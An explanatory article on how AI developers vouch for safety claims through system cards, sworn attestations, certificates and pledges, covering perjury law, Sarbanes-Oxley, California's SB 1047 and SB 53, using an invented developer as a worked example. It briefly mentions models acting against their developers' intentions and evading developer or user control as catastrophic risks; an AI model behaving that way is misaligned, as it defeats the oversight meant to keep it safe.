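# Attestations, certificates and pledges: how AI developers vouch for their safety claims

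## What is a developer claiming, and in what form?

Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models make safety claims, which are public statements about what their models can do, what harm the models might cause and how the company limits that harm. A developer can publish a claim in a technical report, have an executive swear to it, pay an outside body to confirm it, or make it as a public promise. The form determines who is responsible for the claim and what happens if it turns out to be false, and it usually also changes what the developer is claiming.

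### The developers and their documents

These companies are commonly called frontier developers, and each law sets its own threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer that, with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year is a "large" one and has heavier duties. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, contains the full text of the act.

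Developers use capability evaluations to test a model for particular skills, including dangerous ones. For biological weapons, a company might write questions with biologists and compare the model's answers with those of experts. It might also run an uplift trial, in which one group of novices attempts a task with the model and another attempts it without. The difference between the groups' results is the "uplift". Anthropic ran trials of this kind on its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that also tests AI models. Anthropic also tested whether the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. Newer evaluations are more specialised. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic lists tests in RNA sequence design and in predicting the packaging of AAV capsids, the protein shells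 of a virus used in gene therapy.

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangers to test for, which results count as crossing a threshold, and which safeguards must then be in place. Companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, nine of which contained capability thresholds.

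A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers the model's capabilities in chemical and biological weapons and in automated AI research, as well as the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) traces system cards back to the "model card", a short sheet of facts about a trained model. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 ran to 124 pages. Samadi compared release documents from four developers and argues that system cards now serve to justify a release as well as to describe a model. System cards give readers scores and conclusions, but much of the evidence behind the decision stays inside the company.

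### One claim, and what it leaves open

Larkmoor, an invented developer, wants to tell the public that its model L4 gives no serious help in making a biological weapon. Real developers make similar claims. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave "limited" uplift to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, and added that it was uncertain how much the model might speed up people with existing expertise.

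As that caveat shows, Larkmoor's sentence leaves out who is being helped. It also leaves out the baseline for comparison and the type of weapon, and developers fill in these details differently. In the frameworks that METR compared, OpenAI's "High" threshold concerned a novice making a known biological or chemical threat, with the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. Microsoft rated a model "medium" if it gave some help to a PhD-level expert working on a known threat. So a model that helped a trained virologist a little, and a beginner not at all, would be "medium" for Microsoft and below OpenAI's "High" threshold. Both companies could accurately report the same test results and leave readers with different impressions.

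Whether Larkmoor's sentence is true could also depend on whether "L4" means the bare model or the product with its filters on, since it could be false of the model but true of the product. Meta's report on its Muse Spark model treats the two separately, as Samadi describes. Meta found that the model's chemical and biological capability was probably in its high-risk category before safeguards, and judged the remaining risk acceptable once the safeguards were in place.

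*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), written by 59 researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks, uses the term "verifiable claims" for claims that avoid this sort of vagueness. It defines them as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true. They don't require mathematical proof, and the attainable certainty varies from claim to claim. The paper's examples of what developers say range from a promise to follow stated rules on data use, which an outsider with access could check, to a promise to act broadly in line with society's interests, which nobody could check. "No serious help" is closer to the second promise. "Novices with L4 completed no more steps of a laboratory protocol than novices with a search engine" is a verifiable claim, though a much narrower one.

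Brundage and colleagues also borrow a scheme from safety engineering that splits a case into claims, evidence and the arguments that link them. For Larkmoor, the evidence might be the trial with novices. The argument would have to establish that the volunteers resemble real attackers, that the harmless protocol is a good substitute for a dangerous one, and that the testers drew out everything the model could do. The last point is hard to show. When OpenAI released its o1 model, it cautioned that its test results were a lower bound on the risk, because more prompting or further training might reveal more capability. Samadi counts this caveat in the document's favour. L4's test results could therefore be accurate and still leave the claim about weapons in doubt.

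### The same claim in four forms

Here is how Larkmoor might put its claim in a system card:

> In our evaluations, L4 gave people without specialist training limited help towards making a biological weapon. We judge that it remains below the biological threshold in our safety framework. We are less certain about how much it would help trained virologists.

An officer of the company might sign a sworn attestation, which is a statement by a named person under penalty of perjury:

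> I am Larkmoor's chief safety officer. I declare under penalty of perjury that before Larkmoor released L4, it ran every biological evaluation that its safety framework requires, that the system card reports all the results, and that I know of no result above the framework's threshold.

An outside body might issue a certificate (the standard is as fictional as the company):

> We have audited Larkmoor's biological-risk testing of L4 and certify that on 1 June 2026 it met the requirements of Standard X. This certificate expires on 31 May 2027.

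And Larkmoor might publish a pledge:

> Larkmoor will never release a model that gives serious help in making a biological weapon. We believe that AI must protect life.

Five questions bring out the differences.

| | System card | Sworn attestation | Certificate | Pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks? | The company | A named officer | An outside body | The company |
| What does the speaker assert? | A judgement about L4, drawn from test results | Past conduct, and the limits of the officer's own knowledge | That the testing met a standard on a given date | An intention and a value |
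| Against which criterion? | Larkmoor's own threshold | Larkmoor's own framework | A standard that others can read | None precise enough to apply |
| On what evidence? | The company's tests, in summary | Company records and what colleagues told the officer | Whatever the auditors had access to | None yet, since it concerns future releases |
| At what cost if false? | Lost trust; a civil penalty where the law provides one | Prosecution of the officer in person | The body's reputation and perhaps its licence to certify | Mostly embarrassment |

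The second row matters most. Only the system card contains a judgement about how dangerous L4 is. The officer swears that the company ran its tests and reported them, the certifier vouches for the quality of the testing, and the pledge is about what Larkmoor will do with models it may not have built yet. All three could be true of a model that gives a novice a great deal of help. For example, if a framework required only weak tests, the officer could truthfully swear that the company ran them all. Someone who hears only that Larkmoor has "sworn" or "certified" that L4 is safe will probably assume that the oath or certificate covers the system card's judgement.

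Stronger backing tends to come with a narrower claim, because people who face a penalty have good reason to limit their claims to what they can know. An officer knows whether the tests took place far better than she knows what a stranger could do with the model. But the claim doesn't have to narrow. An officer could swear to the judgement itself, and an outside body could test L4 and certify the result against a fixed threshold.

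The consequences in the last row depend on the law as well as on the form. Perjury law covers a false statement made under oath but not the same statement in a press release. SB 53 applies to statements on a particular subject, whether they appear in a system card or a blog post. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which includes the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. It exempts statements that were honest and reasonable in the circumstances. The law can also turn a voluntary promise into a requirement. The companies at Seoul chose to promise safety frameworks, and SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it.

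### The vocabulary of standards bodies

Statements of this kind already have a technical vocabulary, which comes from the trade in ordinary goods. Two international standards organisations, ISO and the IEC, maintain this vocabulary in ISO/IEC 17000. The standard covers conformity assessment, which means demonstrating that something meets stated requirements. Conformity assessment can apply to a product, a process, an organisation or, most relevant here, a claim.

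Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the central definition. Attestation is the "issue of a statement, based on a decision," that someone has demonstrated the "fulfilment of specified requirements". What separates the varieties is who issues the statement. In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard itself, the first party is whoever provides the thing under assessment, or is that thing. A second party has a user's interest in it, as a purchaser does. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. From there the two definitions that matter most for AI are short:

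- A declaration is a first-party attestation.
- A certification is a third-party attestation, in the wording of Gaia-X's *Certification*, with one exception: accreditation, the formal recognition that a certifying body is itself competent.

There is no special word for a second-party attestation, such as a statement by a hospital chain that had tested L4 before buying it.

Under these definitions, Larkmoor's system card is a declaration if it names the requirements that L4 meets. The officer's sworn statement is also a declaration because it comes from the first party, though the threat of prosecution may make it more believable. Larkmoor's pledge falls outside the definitions because a promise about the future doesn't demonstrate that any requirement has been met.

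A statement can remain first-party even when the developer hires an outsider to do the work. Under ISO/IEC 17000, an external body's work is a first-party activity if the body acts on behalf of the provider and under its control. Larkmoor might pay a consultancy to test L4 for biological risk. If Larkmoor can dictate the tests and the wording of the findings, the result is Larkmoor's own assessment, even if the report carries the consultancy's name. Payment alone does not make the work first-party, since certification bodies also charge their clients.

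ISO/IEC also distinguish verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is truthful, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An auditor could verify that the novices in Larkmoor's trial made no more progress with L4 than without it. But an auditor could at most validate the claim that L4 will give no serious help to anyone after release, because that claim is about the future. Plausibility is a lower standard than truth, and developers' most important safety claims are mostly about the future.

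According to a note to the definition of attestation, the resulting assurance does not by itself provide "contractual or other legal guarantees". A false certificate for L4 therefore creates financial liability only if a statute or contract provides for it.

### Four meanings of "attestation"

Outside the standards world the word has three other uses, and all four now turn up in discussions of AI safety.

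In law, to attest is to vouch personally that something is true, usually with a signature and sometimes under oath. The person attesting is often the one whose conduct is in question, as with Larkmoor's officer.

Accountants use "attestation" to mean nearly the reverse of what a lawyer might mean. In an attestation engagement, also called an assurance engagement, an independent practitioner gathers evidence on someone else's claim and gives an opinion on it. The practitioner needs suitable criteria, which are benchmarks precise enough that two competent auditors would reach similar conclusions. "No serious help" is too vague to qualify. An accountant asked for an attestation of L4's safety would expect Larkmoor to make the claim and someone else to attest to it, whereas a lawyer might expect Larkmoor's own officer to do both.

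The conformity-assessment sense covers either arrangement, provided that there are stated requirements and a demonstration that something meets them.

Machine attestation, the cryptographic sense of the term, is a proof that particular software ran on particular hardware. A chip signs the proof, and no person has to vouch for it. It could help show that Larkmoor is serving customers the same L4 that it tested, but it has no bearing on whether L4 is dangerous.

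"Certification" is just as ambiguous. In the United States, the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies sign "certifications" of their companies' financial reports. These are first-party statements, which ISO/IEC 17000 would class as declarations. AI legislation has used the word in the same way. The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an early text of a bill that the governor later vetoed, would have had a state office review "annual certification reports from developers", which were the developers' own accounts of themselves.

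ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2004, confirmed in 2025), a companion standard on suppliers' declarations, tells its users to avoid the term "self-certification" because people mistake it for the work of a certification body. The standard lets a supplier cite outside assessments in its declaration, but the supplier remains fully responsible for what it declares. A system card that quotes an external tester is therefore still the developer's statement.

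"ISO-certified" is a misnomer, because ISO writes standards but doesn't issue certificates. Separate certification bodies issue them, and a complaint about a false certificate goes to the body that issued it.

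## What does a signed, sworn attestation add?

A sworn attestation adds a named person who can go to prison for lying. In the United States this adds less than it might seem, because federal law already punishes many unsworn lies to the government with the same maximum sentence. Neither the sworn nor the unsworn offence covers an honest mistake. How much an oath adds depends on which other false-statement laws apply and how far its wording allows statements that are true but misleading.

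### Perjury, with and without an oath

The general federal perjury statute, section 1621 of title 18, applies when a person willfully states something material that she does not believe. The U.S. Code's *Perjury* (2024) covers statements made after taking an oath before someone with authority to administer it, and written declarations made "under penalty of perjury", with no oath and no official present. FindLaw's *Perjury generally* gives the penalty in either case as a fine, up to five years in prison, or both.

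Under section 1746 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, a signed and dated written declaration can replace a sworn one wherever federal law requires or permits sworn proof. In the wording that FindLaw's *Unsworn declarations under penalty of perjury* reproduces, the signer declares "under penalty of perjury that the foregoing is true and correct" and adds the date.

The condition about federal law matters for AI developers. Larkmoor's officer declared that the company ran every required biological evaluation of L4. If Larkmoor only posts her declaration on its website, no federal law has called for sworn proof, and the formula probably has no effect under section 1621. If a federal rule required or allowed sworn proof of the testing, her declaration would count under that section. The Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, an archived page from a manual for prosecutors, adds that such a declaration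 can support a perjury charge even where the law did not require the signer to swear.

Suppose that a federal rule does apply, and that Larkmoor's framework requires six biological evaluations. The company completed five. It stopped the sixth, a trial with trained virologists, when the early results looked bad, and the officer signed anyway. A prosecutor would have to prove that:

1. she made the statement under oath or in a valid declaration, which the signed document shows;
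2. the statement was false, which the test records show;
3. she did not believe it when she signed, which takes evidence of what she had read or heard;
4. she acted willfully, so that signing the wrong draft by accident would not count;
5. the false part was material, meaning that it could have influenced the agency's decision.

Whether she believed her statement would probably decide the case. If the head of testing had emailed her about the abandoned trial, the prosecutor would have a good case. She would be innocent if she had relied on a summary that listed all six evaluations as complete, even though her statement would be just as false. Courts also apply an old rule of evidence to section 1621, under which the uncorroborated word of a single witness cannot prove that the statement was false.

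### Lying to the government without an oath

Section 1001 of title 18 makes it a crime to lie to the federal government, even when not under oath. The prosecutor must prove that someone knowingly and willfully made a materially false statement, or concealed a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", in a matter within the jurisdiction of the executive, legislative or judicial branch. The usual maximum sentence is again five years in prison. The statement can be oral and needs no signature or special wording. Prosecutors can charge companies as well as individuals.

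Larkmoor might send its system card to a federal agency that tests AI models. If the card listed all six evaluations as complete, and the employee who sent it knew they were not, section 1001 could apply even though nobody had sworn to anything. This charge is in one respect easier to prove, because the rule about corroborating witnesses does not apply to it.

An oath adds no prison time for a false statement that is going to a federal agency anyway, but an officer's signature establishes who made the statement and is answerable for it. Without one, a prosecutor would have to identify who made it from among the dozens of people who contribute to a system card. With or without a signature, the prosecutor would also have to show that this person knew the statement was false.

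An oath adds more when the recipient is a state government. Section 1001 protects the federal government and generally does not cover a lie to California's attorney general, so state law would have to cover it.

### Literal truth, opinion and "to the best of my knowledge"

Samuel Bronston was a film producer whose company went bankrupt. At a hearing, a creditor's lawyer asked him whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any. Bronston replied that the company had held an account in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but he had also held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. A jury convicted him of perjury, and in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. The Court held that Section 1621 does not cover a literally true answer, even if the witness meant to mislead.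 It said it was the lawyer's job to notice that Bronston had not answered the question and to ask again.

No lawyer is there to ask follow-up questions about a written attestation, and the company may have drafted the wording itself. Suppose Larkmoor had rewritten its framework a week before the officer signed, so that it required five evaluations instead of six. Her statement that the company ran every evaluation "that its safety framework requires" would be literally true. If Larkmoor had also stopped the virologists' trial before it produced a final result, her statement "I know of no result above the framework's threshold" would be true as well. A reader would believe that the company had found nothing worrying, and the officer would have a good defence to a perjury charge.

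The Supreme Court returned to the distinction in *Thompson v. United States* (2025), a case about statements to bank regulators. It held that a statute against "false" statements does not cover those that are misleading but not false, though context can help show whether a statement is false. Section 1001's concealment provision covers some half-truths, but courts usually require that the speaker had a legal duty to disclose the missing fact. SB 53 also covers misleading statements, so it is broader in this respect than perjury law.

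An officer can also swear to an opinion. "In my judgement, L4 gives no serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon" is true if she holds that view, however dangerous L4 turns out to be. To convict her, a prosecutor would need evidence that she thought otherwise, such as a message telling a colleague that the model frightened her. Disagreement among her scientists wouldn't be enough. The oath guarantees that she is sincere, which is worth something, but not that she is competent or that the tests were good.

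"To the best of my knowledge" has a similar effect, since it turns a claim about L4 into a claim about what the officer knows. It gives her little added protection against a perjury charge, which already requires that she disbelieved what she signed. But it means that readers can't rely on her for anything she hasn't looked into, and it gives her a reason not to look. The criminal law doctrine of willful blindness partly addresses this. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a person is willfully blind only if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it, so an officer who is merely incurious doesn't qualify.

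Better drafting can close some of these gaps. A regulator could require Larkmoor's officer to sign this instead:

> I have attached a list of every biological evaluation Larkmoor began on L4, including any it stopped, with dates and all results. Before signing, I asked the head of testing in writing whether the list was complete, and I have attached her answer.

The list no longer depends on what the framework requires, and the word "began" covers the abandoned trial. The officer can check every sentence before she signs.

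### What chief executives sign under Sarbanes-Oxley

Since 2002, American law has required chief executives and finance chiefs to sign a certification of this kind with each annual and quarterly report. Congress created the requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which it passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

Section 302 contains the longer certification. The officers state that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission, and the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They take responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep its accounts and disclosures accurate. They certify that they have designed controls to bring material information to their attention and have evaluated whether those controls work. They also confirm that they have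 told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or other employees with a significant role in the controls.

Section 906 requires a shorter statement that the report complies with the securities laws' reporting requirements and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison, or up to $5 million and twenty years if she does so willfully. Section 302 has no criminal penalty of its own, and the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces it through civil cases.

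Neither certification is made under oath, yet the maximum sentence under section 906 is four times the maximum for federal perjury. Legislators can therefore attach severe penalties to a signature without requiring an oath.

The chief executive of a large company does not check its ledgers personally, so many companies use sub-certifications. The controller of each business unit signs a statement that the unit's figures are right and lists any exceptions. Divisional finance chiefs rely on those statements when they sign their own, and the two top officers read the exceptions before they sign. The act does not require sub-certifications, but they give the top officers grounds for believing what they certify and leave a record of who told whom about a problem.

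That record may not be enough to convict anyone. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face charges over a Sarbanes-Oxley certification. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Scrushy had signed the reports, but the government still had to prove that he knew they were false. He argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count.

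### California's perjury clause

The best-documented attempt to put AI developers under oath was California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required their developers to write and follow a "safety and security protocol", roughly what this reference calls a safety framework. An early version already required a senior officer to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The table compares the text of 3 July 2024 (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024) with the final text that both houses passed (California Legislature, *SB 1047*).

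| | July 2024 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly document | "a certification under penalty of perjury of compliance with the requirements of this section" | "a statement of compliance with the requirements of this section" |
| Who signs it | The chief technology officer or a more senior officer | The same |
| Who receives it | The Frontier Model Division, a new state office | The attorney general |
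| First filing | Within 30 days of release | Within 30 days of release, or of first use beyond training and testing |
| Required contents | The harms the model could cause; the risk that the protocol is not enough; how the officer verified compliance | The same |

The July oath covered "the requirements of this section", which included a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Larkmoor's chief technology officer would therefore have sworn to a judgement about how dangerous L4 was, as well as to the company's procedures.

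Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that a perjury conviction in California requires that the defendant knew the statement was false. An honest but wrong prediction about a model is therefore not perjury. In a letter organised by the startup accelerator Y Combinator, opponents of the clause wrongly claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (quoted in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*). Brookings quotes Wiener's reply that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury".

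The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a more careful argument in a letter to Wiener. It accepted that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct, but objected to the "inherent imprecision" of what officers would have to swear to, such as the size of the harms that a model "may reasonably cause". An officer would have to decide which risks to list and how to describe them, and might face prosecution for leaving out some dire but unlikely outcome. This fear looks exaggerated, because perjury requires stating something one believes to be false, and an officer who leaves out a far-fetched scenario has not done that. But an investigation can ruin a career without a conviction, and Brookings reports a warning that an ambitious prosecutor could abuse the clause.

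The firm more convincingly predicted that lawyers would tell their clients to list every imaginable risk, until the certification was too padded to be informative. Its letter cites Joost Impink and colleagues' study of financial disclosures, which found that beyond a certain volume, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. The study didn't cover sworn statements, but Larkmoor's officer would have the same incentive to list too much, because a longer list is less likely to be incomplete and does her no harm.

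Supporters of the clause also had a reasonable but modest case. Brookings notes that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and that convictions are rarer still, and it describes the penalty mainly as a way to stress the need for truth. It adds that deliberately lying about a protocol meant to prevent mass casualties might deserve criminal punishment. On this view, the clause would have had little effect on honest developers and might have deterred a few dishonest ones.

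In a letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) asked for the clause to be removed, calling terms like "perjury" inessential to the bill's main aims. It still wanted the state to be able to act, before any harm had occurred, against companies that made materially false statements about their protocols. Wiener dropped the perjury penalty when he amended the bill on 15 August (Los Angeles Times, 2024). *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written by Nathan Calvin on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's backers, explains that certifications became "statements of compliance", under existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency.

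The switch may have mattered more than Brookings thought. Brookings wrote that it "might not make much difference" because perjury convictions are so rare, but the same amendments also weakened the civil penalties. The July text allowed a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation, even if no one was harmed. The final text allowed that fine only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that filed a false statement about a model that had not yet hurt anyone would have escaped both the perjury charge and the large fine, though the attorney general could still have sought an injunction.

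Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He objected that a law aimed only at large and expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill no longer included the oath by then, so the veto is poor evidence about whether a sworn statement could become law.

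SB 53, California's next attempt after SB 1047, did not bring back the sworn statement. A California State Assembly analysis lists Anthropic among SB 53's supporters. Other legislatures are considering many AI bills, and one of those may include a sworn safety statement. For now, SB 1047's July text is the clearest model for one.

### Signed attestations from software suppliers

Andreessen Horowitz also wrote that, to its knowledge, no government had ever made software developers certify their products' risks under penalty of perjury. The closest American precedents are two schemes for companies that sell to the federal government, both of which rely on signed but unsworn statements about security practices.

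One was the "common form" of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) traces it to an executive order that led the White House budget office to require software vendors to attest that they followed federal guidance on secure software development. The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign the form. It covered practices such as building software in a secure environment and checking it for vulnerabilities, and carried a warning that a willfully false answer could violate section 1001. Like Larkmoor's officer, a vendor was attesting to its own conduct.

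The White House approved the form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*, and the budget office withdrew the government-wide mandate on 23 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes its reasons, including that the policy had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" and had neglected insecure hardware. Agencies can still choose to use the form. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) expects the resulting differences between agencies to create more uncertainty for vendors.

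The industry group SAFECode disagreed that the form was a heavy burden. Its director, Steve Lipner, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements anyway. SAFECode's main concern was that the form covered only part of the federal guidance. If Lipner is right, the form put little burden on companies with mature programmes and changed little about what they did. Any gain would have had to come from weaker vendors that improved their practices before signing, and neither his account nor the budget office's reasons include a measurement of that.

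The Pentagon has taken the opposite approach with its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which began to appear in defence contracts in November 2025. Contractors that handle only basic contract information assess themselves every year against 15 requirements. Those that handle more sensitive unclassified information must meet 110, and many of them will need a certificate from an outside assessor. In either case, a senior "affirming official" must also state every year that the company has implemented the requirements and will maintain them. The affirmation covers the time between outside assessments, when a certificate alone would become out of date.

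A false affirmation can lead to a case under the False Claims Act, a civil law against knowingly making false claims for government money. The government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each claim, and a whistleblower who brings the case receives a share. The main difference from perjury is that "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so an affirming official who signs without looking can make the company liable. Larkmoor's incurious officer would have a defence to perjury but might not have one under the Act.

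Recent settlements show the sums involved, although they concern cybersecurity duties that predate CMMC:

- Raytheon, its parent RTX and the company Nightwing agreed in 2025 to pay $8.4 million over allegations that Raytheon had used a non-compliant computer system for defence work.
- MORSECORP, a defence contractor, agreed in 2025 to pay $4.6 million.
- Pennsylvania State University agreed in 2024 to pay $1.25 million.
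- Georgia Tech's research corporation agreed in 2025 to pay $875,000 over allegations that included a false security score.

MORSECORP's case is the most instructive for AI. In 2021 the company reported a security score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told it that the true score was −142. The company did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. Because the government had a numerical scale and a dated warning, it did not have to argue about opinions. The claim "no serious help towards a biological weapon" has no such scale. The act also applies only where government money is involved, so it could cover what Larkmoor told the Pentagon to win a contract, but not what it told the public.

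### Can one officer know enough to swear?

The objection that no single officer can know enough covers two problems. One is that some facts are scattered among the company's staff. The other is that nobody knows certain facts, such as what a determined attacker could do with L4.

Larkmoor could collect these scattered facts through sub-certifications, which finance departments already use. The head of testing would sign for the list of evaluations, and the head of security would sign for the protection of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to copy the model. The engineer in charge of the release would sign that customers were getting the version the company had tested. Each of them would list any exceptions. Both versions of SB 1047 similarly required the signing officer to describe how she had verified compliance, which materials she had reviewed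 and which outsiders she had relied on. A reader could then judge whether she had done enough, and an officer who had done nothing would have had to admit it or lie.

Even the statement "we followed our own framework" can be ambiguous. Anthropic's July letter admits that its leaders, including the chief executive, spent months drafting the company's framework, and that applying it to a first product launch still "uncovered many ambiguities". An officer could sincerely swear to compliance under one reading of a rule that a colleague reads differently. SB 1047 tried to prevent this by requiring protocols specific enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. Without such a requirement, the officer could attach the interpretation the company used.

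Sworn attestations can't establish a fact that nobody knows. If Larkmoor's scientists don't know how much L4 would help a trained virologist, twenty sub-certifications will only pass their uncertainty up to the officer. If she then swears that L4 is safe, she is still giving her opinion. But she can swear that the scientists are uncertain, that she has disclosed their disagreements and that she has not seen contrary results. These sworn statements are useful because a company that wanted to hide a bad result would need someone to lie in them.

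## What do AI laws demand of a developer's own statements?

The frontier AI laws that American states have passed since the SB 1047 veto require developers to publish statements about their models, but not under oath, and provide for fines if those statements are false. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York and Illinois copied most of its wording for laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, and a bill in Congress adapts it. Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, a regulator asks the developer questions and can fine it for misleading answers.

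### What California makes developers publish

Suppose Larkmoor's revenue is high enough to make it a large frontier developer under SB 53. When it releases L4, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The report must also describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved and what else Larkmoor did to follow its safety framework. According to the text in AGORA's archive, a system card that contains all of this information counts as the report.

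Larkmoor must also publish the framework itself, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. Those summaries stay confidential.

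Frontier developers with lower revenue have much less to publish. Their transparency reports must give a website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions, but need not discuss its dangers. Developers of every size must report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

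### Which false statements break the law

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. Both rules also cover statements made outside the compulsory reports.

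The subject matter is narrow, however. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
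- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

If Larkmoor falsely claimed that L4 never gives harmful medical advice, it would not break this rule, although it might break consumer protection law. The definition also leaves out risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form without an AI model.

A developer can violate SB 53 through carelessness, without knowing that its statement was false. The act exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", and Larkmoor would have to meet both conditions. The officer was innocent of perjury because she had relied on a summary that wrongly listed six completed evaluations. If Larkmoor's system card repeated the error, her sincerity would meet only the first condition. A court would also ask whether it was reasonable for the company to publish the figure, for instance whether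 anyone had compared the summary with the test records. The act doesn't specify who has to prove good faith, but California courts usually require proof from the party claiming an exception.

The word "misleading" also covers literally true statements that deceive, like Samuel Bronston's answer, which perjury law did not cover. If Larkmoor dropped the abandoned trial from its framework and then announced that it had run every required evaluation, the attorney general could argue that the announcement misled readers even though it was true.

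Opinions are harder to assess, and much of a system card consists of them, such as "L4 remains below our biological threshold". Courts might borrow from *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), in which the Supreme Court considered opinions in documents for investors. It held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. Under that approach, Larkmoor could safely publish an honest judgement that later proved wrong, but it would face more legal risk if it had left out that its own virologists disagreed.

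### Penalties and enforcement in California

Civil penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million. The $1 million limit also applies when a large developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. If Larkmoor's framework required six evaluations, and the company ran five but claimed six, the state could allege two violations, one for skipping an evaluation and one for the false claim.

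SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements. A developer that fails to follow its own framework has no equivalent defence, even if it sincerely believed it was complying.

SB 53 forbids smaller developers from lying about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller one that lied would break the law without owing a fine under it. The attorney general could still use California's general unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices, because SB 53 expressly leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place.

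Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53. The evidence that a statement is false will usually be inside the company, so the state depends heavily on employees to come forward. The law protects staff who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. Unlike whistleblowers under the False Claims Act, who can receive a share of the penalty, these employees receive none of it.

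### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a different rule. Developers could not "knowingly" make false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents they produced under the act, according to the National Law Review's summary. The governor signed that version on 19 December 2025. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that an amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced it.

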